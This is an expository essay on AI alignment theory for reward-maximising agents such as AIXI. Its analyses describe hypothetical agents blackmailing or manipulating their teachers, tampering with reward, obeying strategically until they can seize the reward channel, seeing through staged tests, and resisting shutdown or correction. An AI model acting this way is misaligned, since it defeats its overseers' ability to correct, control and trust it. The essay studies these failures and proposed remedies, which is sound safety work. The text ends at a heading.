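An agent with a human teacher can also manipulate the teacher instead of tampering with the reward signal. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) treats these as separate problems. A robot corrupts the signal if it has a reward button on its head and learns to press it by banging its head against a wall. An agent influences the human if it gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything, or plants false memories of good deeds that it hasn't yet been rewarded for.

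The agent can also change what the teacher sees. It might hack the teacher's news feed and add stories about how much the agent has improved the world. In a milder case that has already happened, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand where a non-expert observer would think it had grasped the object.

Securing the channel doesn't prevent these other methods. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a household robot's remote control works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends rewards through an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or the power from its charging outlet drops. The reward signal is still authentic, because the owner did press the button.

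This is the "manipulate or threaten" item in Hutter's 2012 list, and it doesn't conflict with learning from the teacher. A robot needs an accurate model of its owner to know that threatening the owner's records would work. An owner who honestly explains what they care about helps the robot build that model, and the robot can trust everything the owner says while using it to make threats.

AIXI chooses between honest work, bribery and blackmail only by how much reward it expects from each. Everitt and Hutter show that when a human gives the reward, any history with a reward of 1 in every cycle is optimal, whatever the agent did to get it.

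*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid game to illustrate reward tampering. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but its user wants only diamonds. One switch sets the reward for each diamond to +1 or −1, and another does the same for rocks. By mistake, the switches start out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both switches. The agent can also flip a switch itself by standing on it.

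On a board with one diamond and two rocks, an agent that visits the user and then does the intended task ends up with a reward of 1 per step. If it avoids the user and collects the rocks, it gets 2. An optimal reward maximiser sets both switches to +1 and collects everything, which gets it 3. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because the user assumed that the agent would come by for the correction. The teacher can therefore lose control of the reward even if nobody forbids the visit or damages anything.

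### Would hacking its reward kill AIXI?

In 2012, Hutter considered whether AIXI would hack its own reward system. Under "Drugs" in his list, he answered "Likely no" because the long-term reward would be small, and added "death" in brackets. Everitt and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment that makes this plausible, in which rats that could stimulate their brain's pleasure centre by pressing a button soon forgot to eat and sleep. A robot that pressed its reward button until its battery died would get little reward over its lifetime.

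But AIXI maximises reward over its whole lifetime, so it would foresee the flat battery and have a reason to arrange a power supply before taking the button. Ring and Orseau make the related point that their reward maximiser, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information while it uses the delusion box. Hutter's argument is therefore much weaker against hacking that AIXI has prepared for than against careless hacking.

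Hutter's answer already referred to Ring and Orseau's paper, and his later work leans toward the opposite view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, refers to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", where "eventual" leaves open how long AIXI would obey first. The argument about the box and the camera followed two years later.

### Obey or seize

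Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and receives a reward of *q* per cycle for obeying the teacher. If it tries to seize the reward channel, it succeeds with probability *p* and then receives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. If it fails, the teacher never gives it any reward again.

Obeying for life is worth 1,000*q*, and seizing now is worth 1,000*p*. AIXI therefore seizes the channel only if *p* exceeds *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, AIXI obeys, because an extra 0.1 per cycle doesn't justify a one-in-two chance of losing everything.

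Now suppose that *p* is 0.95, but will rise to 0.99 if AIXI spends another 100 cycles learning how the building works. Its options are:

- Obey for life: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
- Seize now: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
- Obey for 100 cycles, then seize: 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.99 = 981.

AIXI obeys and waits, even though seizing now is better than obeying for life. It would wait up to 444 cycles for the same improvement. With 900 cycles left and *p* at 0.99, waiting one more cycle is worthwhile if it raises *p* by more than about 0.0001. With 900,000 cycles left, an increase of one in ten million is enough. An agent with a long future can therefore obey for a very long time while making tiny improvements to its chances.

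Cohen gives the same reason for expecting an advanced agent to delay. If it did anything that looked bad before it had secure control, people would switch it off, so early attempts are a poor way to get long-term reward.

Both of Hutter's answers can therefore be true of one agent. While AIXI waits to gain control of the reward channel, it trusts the teacher because the teacher's instructions correctly indicate which actions will bring reward. It also defers to the teacher, following orders it would otherwise ignore. Once it controls the channel, its reward no longer depends on what the teacher wants, so it stops trusting and deferring.

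The table below shows how high *p* must be for seizing now to beat obeying for life. It starts from the case with 1,000 cycles and *q* = 0.9, and each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Seizing now beats obeying for life if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 |
| The teacher pays only 0.5 per cycle for obedience | 0.50 |
| Flattering the teacher safely raises the pay to 0.95 | 0.95 |
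| After a failed attempt, AIXI still gets 0.5 per cycle | 0.80 |
| After a failed attempt, AIXI still gets 0.85 per cycle | 0.33 |
| The seized channel works for only 800 cycles | Never |
| In each cycle, the teacher may retire an obedient AIXI, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.57 |

The row with 800 cycles matches Hutter's guess. If hacking shortens AIXI's life by a fifth, then hacking gets it only 800 even when success is certain, less than the 900 it gets for obeying. The guess is correct whenever AIXI needs people to keep it running and can't replace them.

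A teacher who is easy to flatter is in less danger of losing the reward button, because an agent that already gets high reward has less to gain by taking it. If obedience already brings the maximum reward of 1, the agent has no motive to take the button. Everitt and colleagues note the same exception for an agent whose reward function gives every state the maximum. But a teacher who gives full reward for everything can't use it to teach anything. And *q* is the reward AIXI expects from obeying, so it falls below 1 if the teacher might die, run out of patience or change their mind.

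A risk of retirement gives AIXI a reason to seize control sooner. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being retired each cycle, obeying for 100 cycles and then seizing control has an expected reward of only about 892. That is less than it expects from trying immediately with a 95 percent chance of success, so it tries immediately. A short remaining life can instead make AIXI keep obeying. If it has only 100 cycles left and must spend 50 of them preparing without reward, even an attempt certain to succeed would bring 50, compared with 90 for obeying.

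The model also assumes that rewards are never negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that rescaling or shifting the rewards can turn AIXI from suicidal to dogmatically self-preserving. In our example, suppose the teacher subtracts 1 from every reward, so that obedience gives −0.1 per cycle and a successful seizure gives 0. If a failed attempt kills AIXI, that also counts as 0. Obeying for life is then worth −100, while an attempt is worth 0 whether it succeeds or fails, so AIXI tries at once, however unlikely it is to succeed. A teacher who switched from rewards to punishments alone could cause this unintentionally.

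### What a record of obedience tells an observer

Suppose an observer watches the first 100 of those 1,000 cycles and sees AIXI carry out every order. The observer thinks three kinds of agent are equally likely. The first is content and would never seize the channel. The second is waiting for better odds. The third is careless and has a 5 percent chance of trying to seize it in each cycle.

The careless agent would get through 100 cycles without an attempt only about once in 170 times, so the observer can almost rule it out. But the other two were certain to obey, so the observer can't use the record to tell them apart. The probability of each rises from 33 percent to almost 50 percent, which means the perfect record has made it more likely that the agent is waiting for its chance.

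The record shows that the agent understands its orders, and it is decent evidence of what the agent will do in the next cycle if its opportunities stay the same. An observer who knows that the agent is AIXI can infer that in each cycle it either thought its chances were too low or expected them to improve enough to be worth the wait. The record is weak evidence of what AIXI will do once it knows the building better or has more control over its own power supply.

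Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of reward hacking in earlier literature are benign and that people can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that pursuing a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. In the model, a weak agent's teachers can reverse its hacks, so those hacks tell us little about an agent that can stop its teachers from correcting it.

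How harshly the teacher punishes failed attempts to take control of the reward affects how much it can learn from AIXI's record. If AIXI would lose almost no reward by failing, it tries while its chances are still poor, and the teacher probably catches it and learns about the motive. If AIXI would lose everything, it waits until it is almost certain to succeed. Harsh punishment therefore produces a longer record of obedience, but it also makes the first visible attempt much more likely to succeed.

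A record of high rewards is even less useful than a record of obedience. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports experiments with the rocks and diamonds in which a standard learning agent soon discovered that tampering increased its reward. It collected more reward than an agent designed not to tamper, but did much worse with the diamonds. An observer therefore needs a way to measure performance on the task that doesn't depend on the reward channel. Comparing the rewards the teacher sent with those the agent received would expose tampering with the wire, but it would miss blackmail.

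The most informative record would include cycles in which AIXI had an excellent chance to seize the channel, expected no better one, and still obeyed. A teacher could try to create such cycles by leaving the button apparently unguarded. But suppose AIXI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the teacher staged the opportunity, and a 99 percent chance that it would succeed if the opportunity were real. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, just below the 0.9 it needs, so it obeys. The teacher learns about AIXI's motives only if AIXI is at least 91 percent sure that the opportunity is real, which is hard to arrange because AIXI is much better at predicting the teacher than the teacher is at predicting AIXI.

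## Would it let people correct it or switch it off?

AIXI collects reward only while it is running, so with rewards between 0 and 1, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If every reward is negative, it has a reason to get itself shut down as soon as it can. In both cases, people's wishes matter to AIXI only as far as they affect its reward.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin and colleagues define death for AIXI as the end of its percepts, where a percept is one cycle's observation and reward. AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never arrives, it never acts again.

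Some programs in the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible percepts in a cycle add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die in that cycle. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the expected reward, and they prove that the agent therefore behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever.

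This zero stays fixed when a designer changes the other rewards. Suppose AIXI has 100 cycles left and expects an average reward of 0.6 in each.

| Added to every reward | Value of staying on | Value of shutdown | AIXI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | Staying on |
| −0.5 | 10 | 0 | Staying on |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −40 | 0 | Shutdown |

Adding the same constant to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices, because the total for each option changes by the same amount. But if the constant is negative and 100 rewards remain, an AIXI that shuts down now avoids all 100 deductions, so shutdown looks better as the deductions grow.

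Martin and colleagues prove how an agent that already knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. If rewards can't be negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as another action offers some reward. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent given such rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, ideally before it became a threat, and nobody would have to define the danger point in advance. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. The tripwire also wouldn't give people control, since the agent would choose when to destroy itself.

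The longer AIXI survives a risk of being switched off, the less likely it thinks that risk is. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds, one where the off switch has a 10 percent chance of going off in each cycle and one where it never does. After AIXI has survived 50 cycles, the odds on the dangerous world are about 1 to 194. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for that world, and AIXI can't learn from its death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it takes approaches zero, however dangerous that course is.

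This applies only to risks that AIXI has already taken. If it has never disobeyed, it can go on believing that disobedience would get it switched off. And if people restart it after each shutdown, it receives percepts again and can learn about the switch in the ordinary way.

### Does silence have to mean death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Some programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the lowest possible rewards from that point on.

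If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as death. Otherwise the two can differ, as in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a one-in-two chance that the agent receives no percept in that cycle or any later one. Rewards have a weight of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

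- Always choosing action 1 is worth 1.
- If silence means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3.
- If silence means the lowest possible reward, which here is 1, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3.

So the agent that equates silence with death plays safe, while the pessimistic agent takes the risk.

Under the pessimistic rule, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's behaviour, because the value of silence shifts with the other rewards. This also disables the tripwire, because an agent with rewards from −1 to 0 treats silence as a reward of −1 forever and has no reason to seek it.

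Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They also mention rescaling the probabilities, which drops programs once they stop printing. An AIXI built this way would never expect its percepts to end. It could still expect a long stretch of blank observations with no reward after somebody presses the switch, and it would try to avoid that.

### What a correctable agent must do

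*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The paper lists four minimum requirements, and AIXI meets none of them reliably.

| A corrigible agent must | AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Resists if resistance raises its expected reward |
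| Not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Deceives them if this pays better than honesty |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Leaves a broken off switch alone unless repairing or reporting it pays |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds | Builds whichever successor brings the most reward, with or without an off switch |

A teacher could reward AIXI for letting people correct it or switch it off, and AIXI might comply for years while waiting for a chance to seize the reward channel. The teacher could also penalise deception, but Soares and colleagues object that this leads the agent to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want a design that never gives the agent a motive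 to deceive.

They then study a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its normal work.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't reliably make an agent indifferent to being shut down. If the agent expects a reward of 90 from its normal work and would get 80 for shutting down, it will give up some reward to keep people away from the off button. If it would get 95 for shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm people. A shutdown reward of 90 makes it indifferent only until the reward it expects from its normal work changes.

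Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. If U_N measures success at normal work and U_S measures success at shutting down, an agent that has taken action *a* receives this correction when someone presses the button:

$$f(a) = \mathbf{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbf{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down on request and won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But it also plans exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machinery also stops when the button is pressed.

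The agent can even have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The correction then gives it the same 10 when the button is pressed on tails. In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution.

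A further problem with compensating AIXI is that its reward arrives in a percept, so it can't receive any after it has shut down. The teacher would have to either keep it running long enough to compensate it or replace its formula with another.

### Making an agent ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot can earn a reward of 0.6 by sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, fetching boxes is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even when it is dry.

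Their remedy is to build the interruption into the agent, so that it temporarily changes how the agent acts and doesn't look like part of the task. If π is the agent's normal policy, the policy it actually follows is

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *I*(*h*) is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 if not, π^INT is what the agent does when interrupted (such as standing still), and θₜ is the chance that a press works at time *t*. This chance must approach 1 over time, but it has to start below 1 because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation might never learn what to do there.

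An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, its normal policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learning method passes can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate *Q* of how much reward each action leads to. After each step they move the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \;\;\text{(Q-learning)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}) \;\;\text{(Sarsa)}$$

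where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else, so interruptions don't lower its estimates. Sarsa uses the action the agent really takes next, so they do.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent can take one of two routes. The first gives a reward of 0.9 per step with no interruptions. The second gives 1 per step, but people can interrupt the agent at every second step. Without interruptions, the second route is worth 2 and the first 1.8. If at least half of the possible interruptions happen, the second is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the first. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: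 updating it with the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted.

These results assume a limited number of situations, each of which the agent can always get back to. Orseau and Armstrong have a weaker result for general computable environments, which covers only the deterministic ones. Their agent goes through a fixed list of hypotheses and acts on the first that fits its history, but it sometimes explores at random, in bursts that get longer over time. Its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero if θₜ is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, about one press in 14 still fails after a million steps.

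"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes AIXI as a poor candidate for safe interruption because it explores too little. Still, AIXI might not learn to avoid interruptions that override its actions. Its formula picks the best action at every future step, so it plans as if it will choose all its later actions itself. If its history records the forced actions as its own, it has no evidence that its surroundings interfere with it. If the history instead records the actions it chose, the interruptions look like part of the world, and AIXI learns to avoid them, as Sarsa does.

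Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so they don't address the problem of an agent seizing its reward channel. An agent that ignores interruptions also has no reason to keep the button working, and might take it apart if it needed the wire. It also won't prepare for a shutdown scheduled for two o'clock every night, a case Orseau and Armstrong leave for future work.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

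A machine would have a reason to keep its off switch working if it saw a person's decision to press the switch as evidence that the machine was about to make a mistake. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

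Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Letting a perfect judge decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information.

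Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e.$$

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. With equal stakes like these, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. If it were 99 percent sure that the act was good, it would defer only if the person's error rate was below 1 percent. If it were certain, any chance of human error would be a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from their signals. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

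Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it then couldn't identify useful actions to propose. They also accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

### Where AIXI differs

Suppose an act might bring AIXI a reward of +10 or −10, and a person who knows which would switch it off only in the bad case. AIXI then prefers to wait for the person's decision before acting. If rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI has no such reason to wait, because shutdown counts as 0 and no act can bring less than that.

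The robot and AIXI differ when what the person wants no longer matches the reward. Suppose AIXI controls its reward channel and knows that the act will bring a reward of 10 whatever anybody thinks. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot in the game would take this as evidence that the act is worth −10. AIXI would learn that the person objects but still expect a reward of 10, so it would block the switch.

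Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person whose decision is unrelated to the value of the act and therefore provides no information about it. If such a person allows the act half the time, deferring is worth 1 in our example, and acting is worth 2. Once AIXI controls its reward channel, the person's objections are equally uninformative about its reward.

AIXI may be very unsure how to obtain reward, but it is always certain that reward is what matters, because its formula adds up the rewards whichever program is true. It has no hypothesis that it should be maximising something else, so nothing a teacher says or does can give it evidence that it should.

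### What happens when the robot has learned enough?

Deference in the off-switch game depends on the robot's uncertainty, and the robot benefits from reducing it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders, which are usually good but sometimes mistaken. They prove that the best robot does at least as well for the person as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

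Milli and colleagues see some benefit in a robot that sometimes disobeys, because one that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders. But this benefit depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Suppose a heater has low, medium and high settings, and the robot's model allows only for people who want more heat and people who want less. Medium is then never the single best setting, so the robot has no reason to obey someone who asks for it. Milli and colleagues found that leaving things people care about out of the model makes the robot less obedient than it should be, while adding irrelevant ones makes it more obedient. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

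Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection, which he calls the problem of "fully updated deference". A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to study them. Once it has learned all it can, their decision to switch it off gives it no new information about their preferences, so it has no reason to let them. If it has drawn the wrong conclusion because its designers gave it a faulty way of interpreting evidence, more evidence won't correct the fault.

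Soares and colleagues had already described programmers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and who expect to stop any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and is eager to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch before it had finished learning, learn the rest from those sources, and then decide for itself.

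Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot still needs an off switch after it has correctly learned what people want, because a person may know a crucial fact that the robot lacks and see that its plan will end in disaster. That gives the robot a reason to listen. This doesn't help if the robot thinks it already has the facts or has misunderstood people's preferences, which is when people would most need the switch.

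### Everything depends on the prior

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Hutter co-wrote, models the robot's uncertainty by having "Nature" draw the value of the act from a probability distribution before the robot moves. Someone has to choose that distribution for a real robot.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how much depends on this choice. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth

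$$0.9 \times 45\,(1 - e) - 0.1 \times 5\,e = 40.5 - 41e.$$

If *e* is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking. The limit is so low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a correct one saves only 5. Mistakes might happen because Alice is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her.

Neth points out that learning from Alice is different from deferring to her. By Good's theorem, Rob can't expect to lose by hearing her answer and then choosing for itself. With an error rate of 2 percent, it would listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls this "cold comfort". Rob's designers made it uncertain so that they wouldn't have to write down the right reward function, but now they need to give it the right prior.

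Neth also argues that real machines may not value information at all, because they may follow decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes or be unsure that they will revise their beliefs correctly. These reasons don't apply to AIXI, but the problem of misleading answers does. Neth's argument doesn't rule out that a robot with a reasonable prior would defer most of the time, though a single failure to defer could be permanent. It does refute the idea that uncertainty alone guarantees deference.

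### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (a January 2026 workshop paper) makes deference a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi first proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward to raise it permanently to more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophes still bring some reward. Nayebi extends the proof to environments as general as AIXI's.

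The alternative has five separate utilities, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Waiting for approval.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights that stop the task from outweighing the safety goals. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and every irreversible act is penalised by at least 0.5 before weighting. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting lowers its weighted score by 2 × 73 = 146. It can gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 from lying, irreversible effects and the task combined.

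In a single round, this agent's best policy is therefore always to wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it defers no matter how often the person is wrong. This makes it controllable but not necessarily useful, and Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. An agent that always waits for approval will do harm if its overseer approves harmful acts.

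The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. The agent scores for waiting in every round, and shutdown would end those points, which seems to give a far-sighted agent a motive to prevent it. Nayebi's theorem rules this out by requiring large safety margins. In the example, the margin for waiting is 146 − 145 = 1. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor per round and the task is counted at its maximum value. But the smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means a point in the next round counts less than a ninth as much as a point now.

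Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. The upper bound on the chance of failure is proportional to these errors but grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the factor that depends on the number of rounds is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly for agents that are very short-sighted and almost free of errors.

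Nayebi uses the halting problem to prove that no general method can determine whether a hacked agent will ever violate these rules, but shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi leaves open how to learn the five utilities in practice.

A teacher couldn't give AIXI these priorities by calculating the weighted sum and sending it as the reward, because AIXI would again be maximising a single reward stream and would gain by tampering with it.

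## Can an agent be designed to hand control to a mentor?

An agent can be designed to do this, at least in theory. Since 2019, researchers have described several agents that provably let a mentor act in their place under certain conditions and still eventually earn about as much reward as the mentor, or more.

These agents defer because a rule outside the reward calculation makes them. Most of them contain a planner, which looks for rewarding actions much as AIXI does, and a separate test that determines whether the planner or the mentor picks the next action. Suppose the planner calculates an expected reward of 0.9 per cycle from its own plan and 0.7 from leaving the next few steps to the mentor. Plain AIXI, given a button that hands over control, would not press it. An agent with a separate test might hand over control whenever its best plan has at least a 2 percent chance of disaster,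 even if the planner predicts more reward from going ahead. The planner also values each plan as if it will make all the later choices itself, so its calculations leave out the possibility that the mentor will take over.

Choosing a rule for when the agent should defer is hard, because deferring too rarely can lead it into a trap and deferring too often leaves the mentor to do all the work.

### Learning which actions are safe

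*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from two worlds like Hutter's heaven and hell. Action *b* leads to a trap in the first world, and action *a* leads to a trap in the second. Kosoy adds a third option, delegating, in which an advisor picks *a* or *b* and the agent sees the choice.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a world and how the advisor behaves in it. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. At first, neither action passes, because the advisor would never take *b* in the first world or *a* in the second, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor takes *a*, the agent can rule out the second world and safely take *a* by itself from then on.

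Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane". Such an advisor never enters a trap, and in every state has a probability above ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The advisor can still perform poorly. Suppose there are ten harmless buttons and only one gives a reward. An advisor who presses them at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, and an agent that always delegated would earn a tenth of the possible reward. Since the advisor might press any of the buttons, Kosoy's agent can safely press them itself and learn which one gives the reward. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.

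An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with some better policy. For an agent that looks about *H* rounds ahead, Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than *H* to the power of 3/4, and that the number of delegations typically grows no faster than *H* to the power of 1/4. If we ignore the constants, an agent that looks 100 million rounds ahead loses about 1 percent of the possible reward and delegates about 100 times.

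The limit on regret also grows roughly as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the limit exceeds the total available reward until the agent looks about 10¹⁸ rounds ahead, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful over shorter horizons. The proof also assumes finitely many states, which the agent can observe directly. AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses and never sees the same history twice, so Kosoy's result doesn't carry over to it.

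### Deferring to gain information

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, which showed how dangerous it is for an agent to try everything, also describes an alternative called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee works in environments as general as AIXI's. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward over all its world-models, as AIXI does.

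Mentee has beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the world. It estimates how much both sets of beliefs would change if it watched the mentor for *m* steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer:

$$\beta(h) = \sum_{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h)\Big\}$$

Here β(*h*) is the probability of deferring after history *h*, and V^IG is how much information Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps with the mentor. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. Looking back over *k* steps gives Mentee a chance to stay with the mentor throughout a stretch that looked informative at its start. The fractions in front, summed over all *m* and *k*, equal 1, so β can't exceed 1.

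Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a limited amount to learn. If the total is 100 bits, Mentee can expect at most 100 separate stretches that each teach it at least one bit. Its probability of deferring therefore tends to zero. By then it can predict the results of following the mentor, so it would switch to the mentor's policy if that were better than its own. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided it doesn't look further and further ahead as it gets older.

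An approximation of Mentee was also tested on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and a trap gave −30 in every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 6.7 percent of steps. It collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. The test was small and its mentor unusually well informed, but it shows that an agent can learn from a mentor who is safe without being good at the task.

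Cohen, Catt and Hutter considered having the mentor veto dangerous actions instead. They accept that a veto is better if the mentor can recognise every danger, because it interferes less. But a mentor might avoid a complicated disaster only because they would never think of the steps that lead to it. Such a mentor is safe to follow but might not notice an agent starting on those steps. The off-switch game has the same weakness, because the person has to judge what the robot proposes.

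Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts for itself, it may still misjudge an action it has never seen and destroy itself.

### Planning for the worst case

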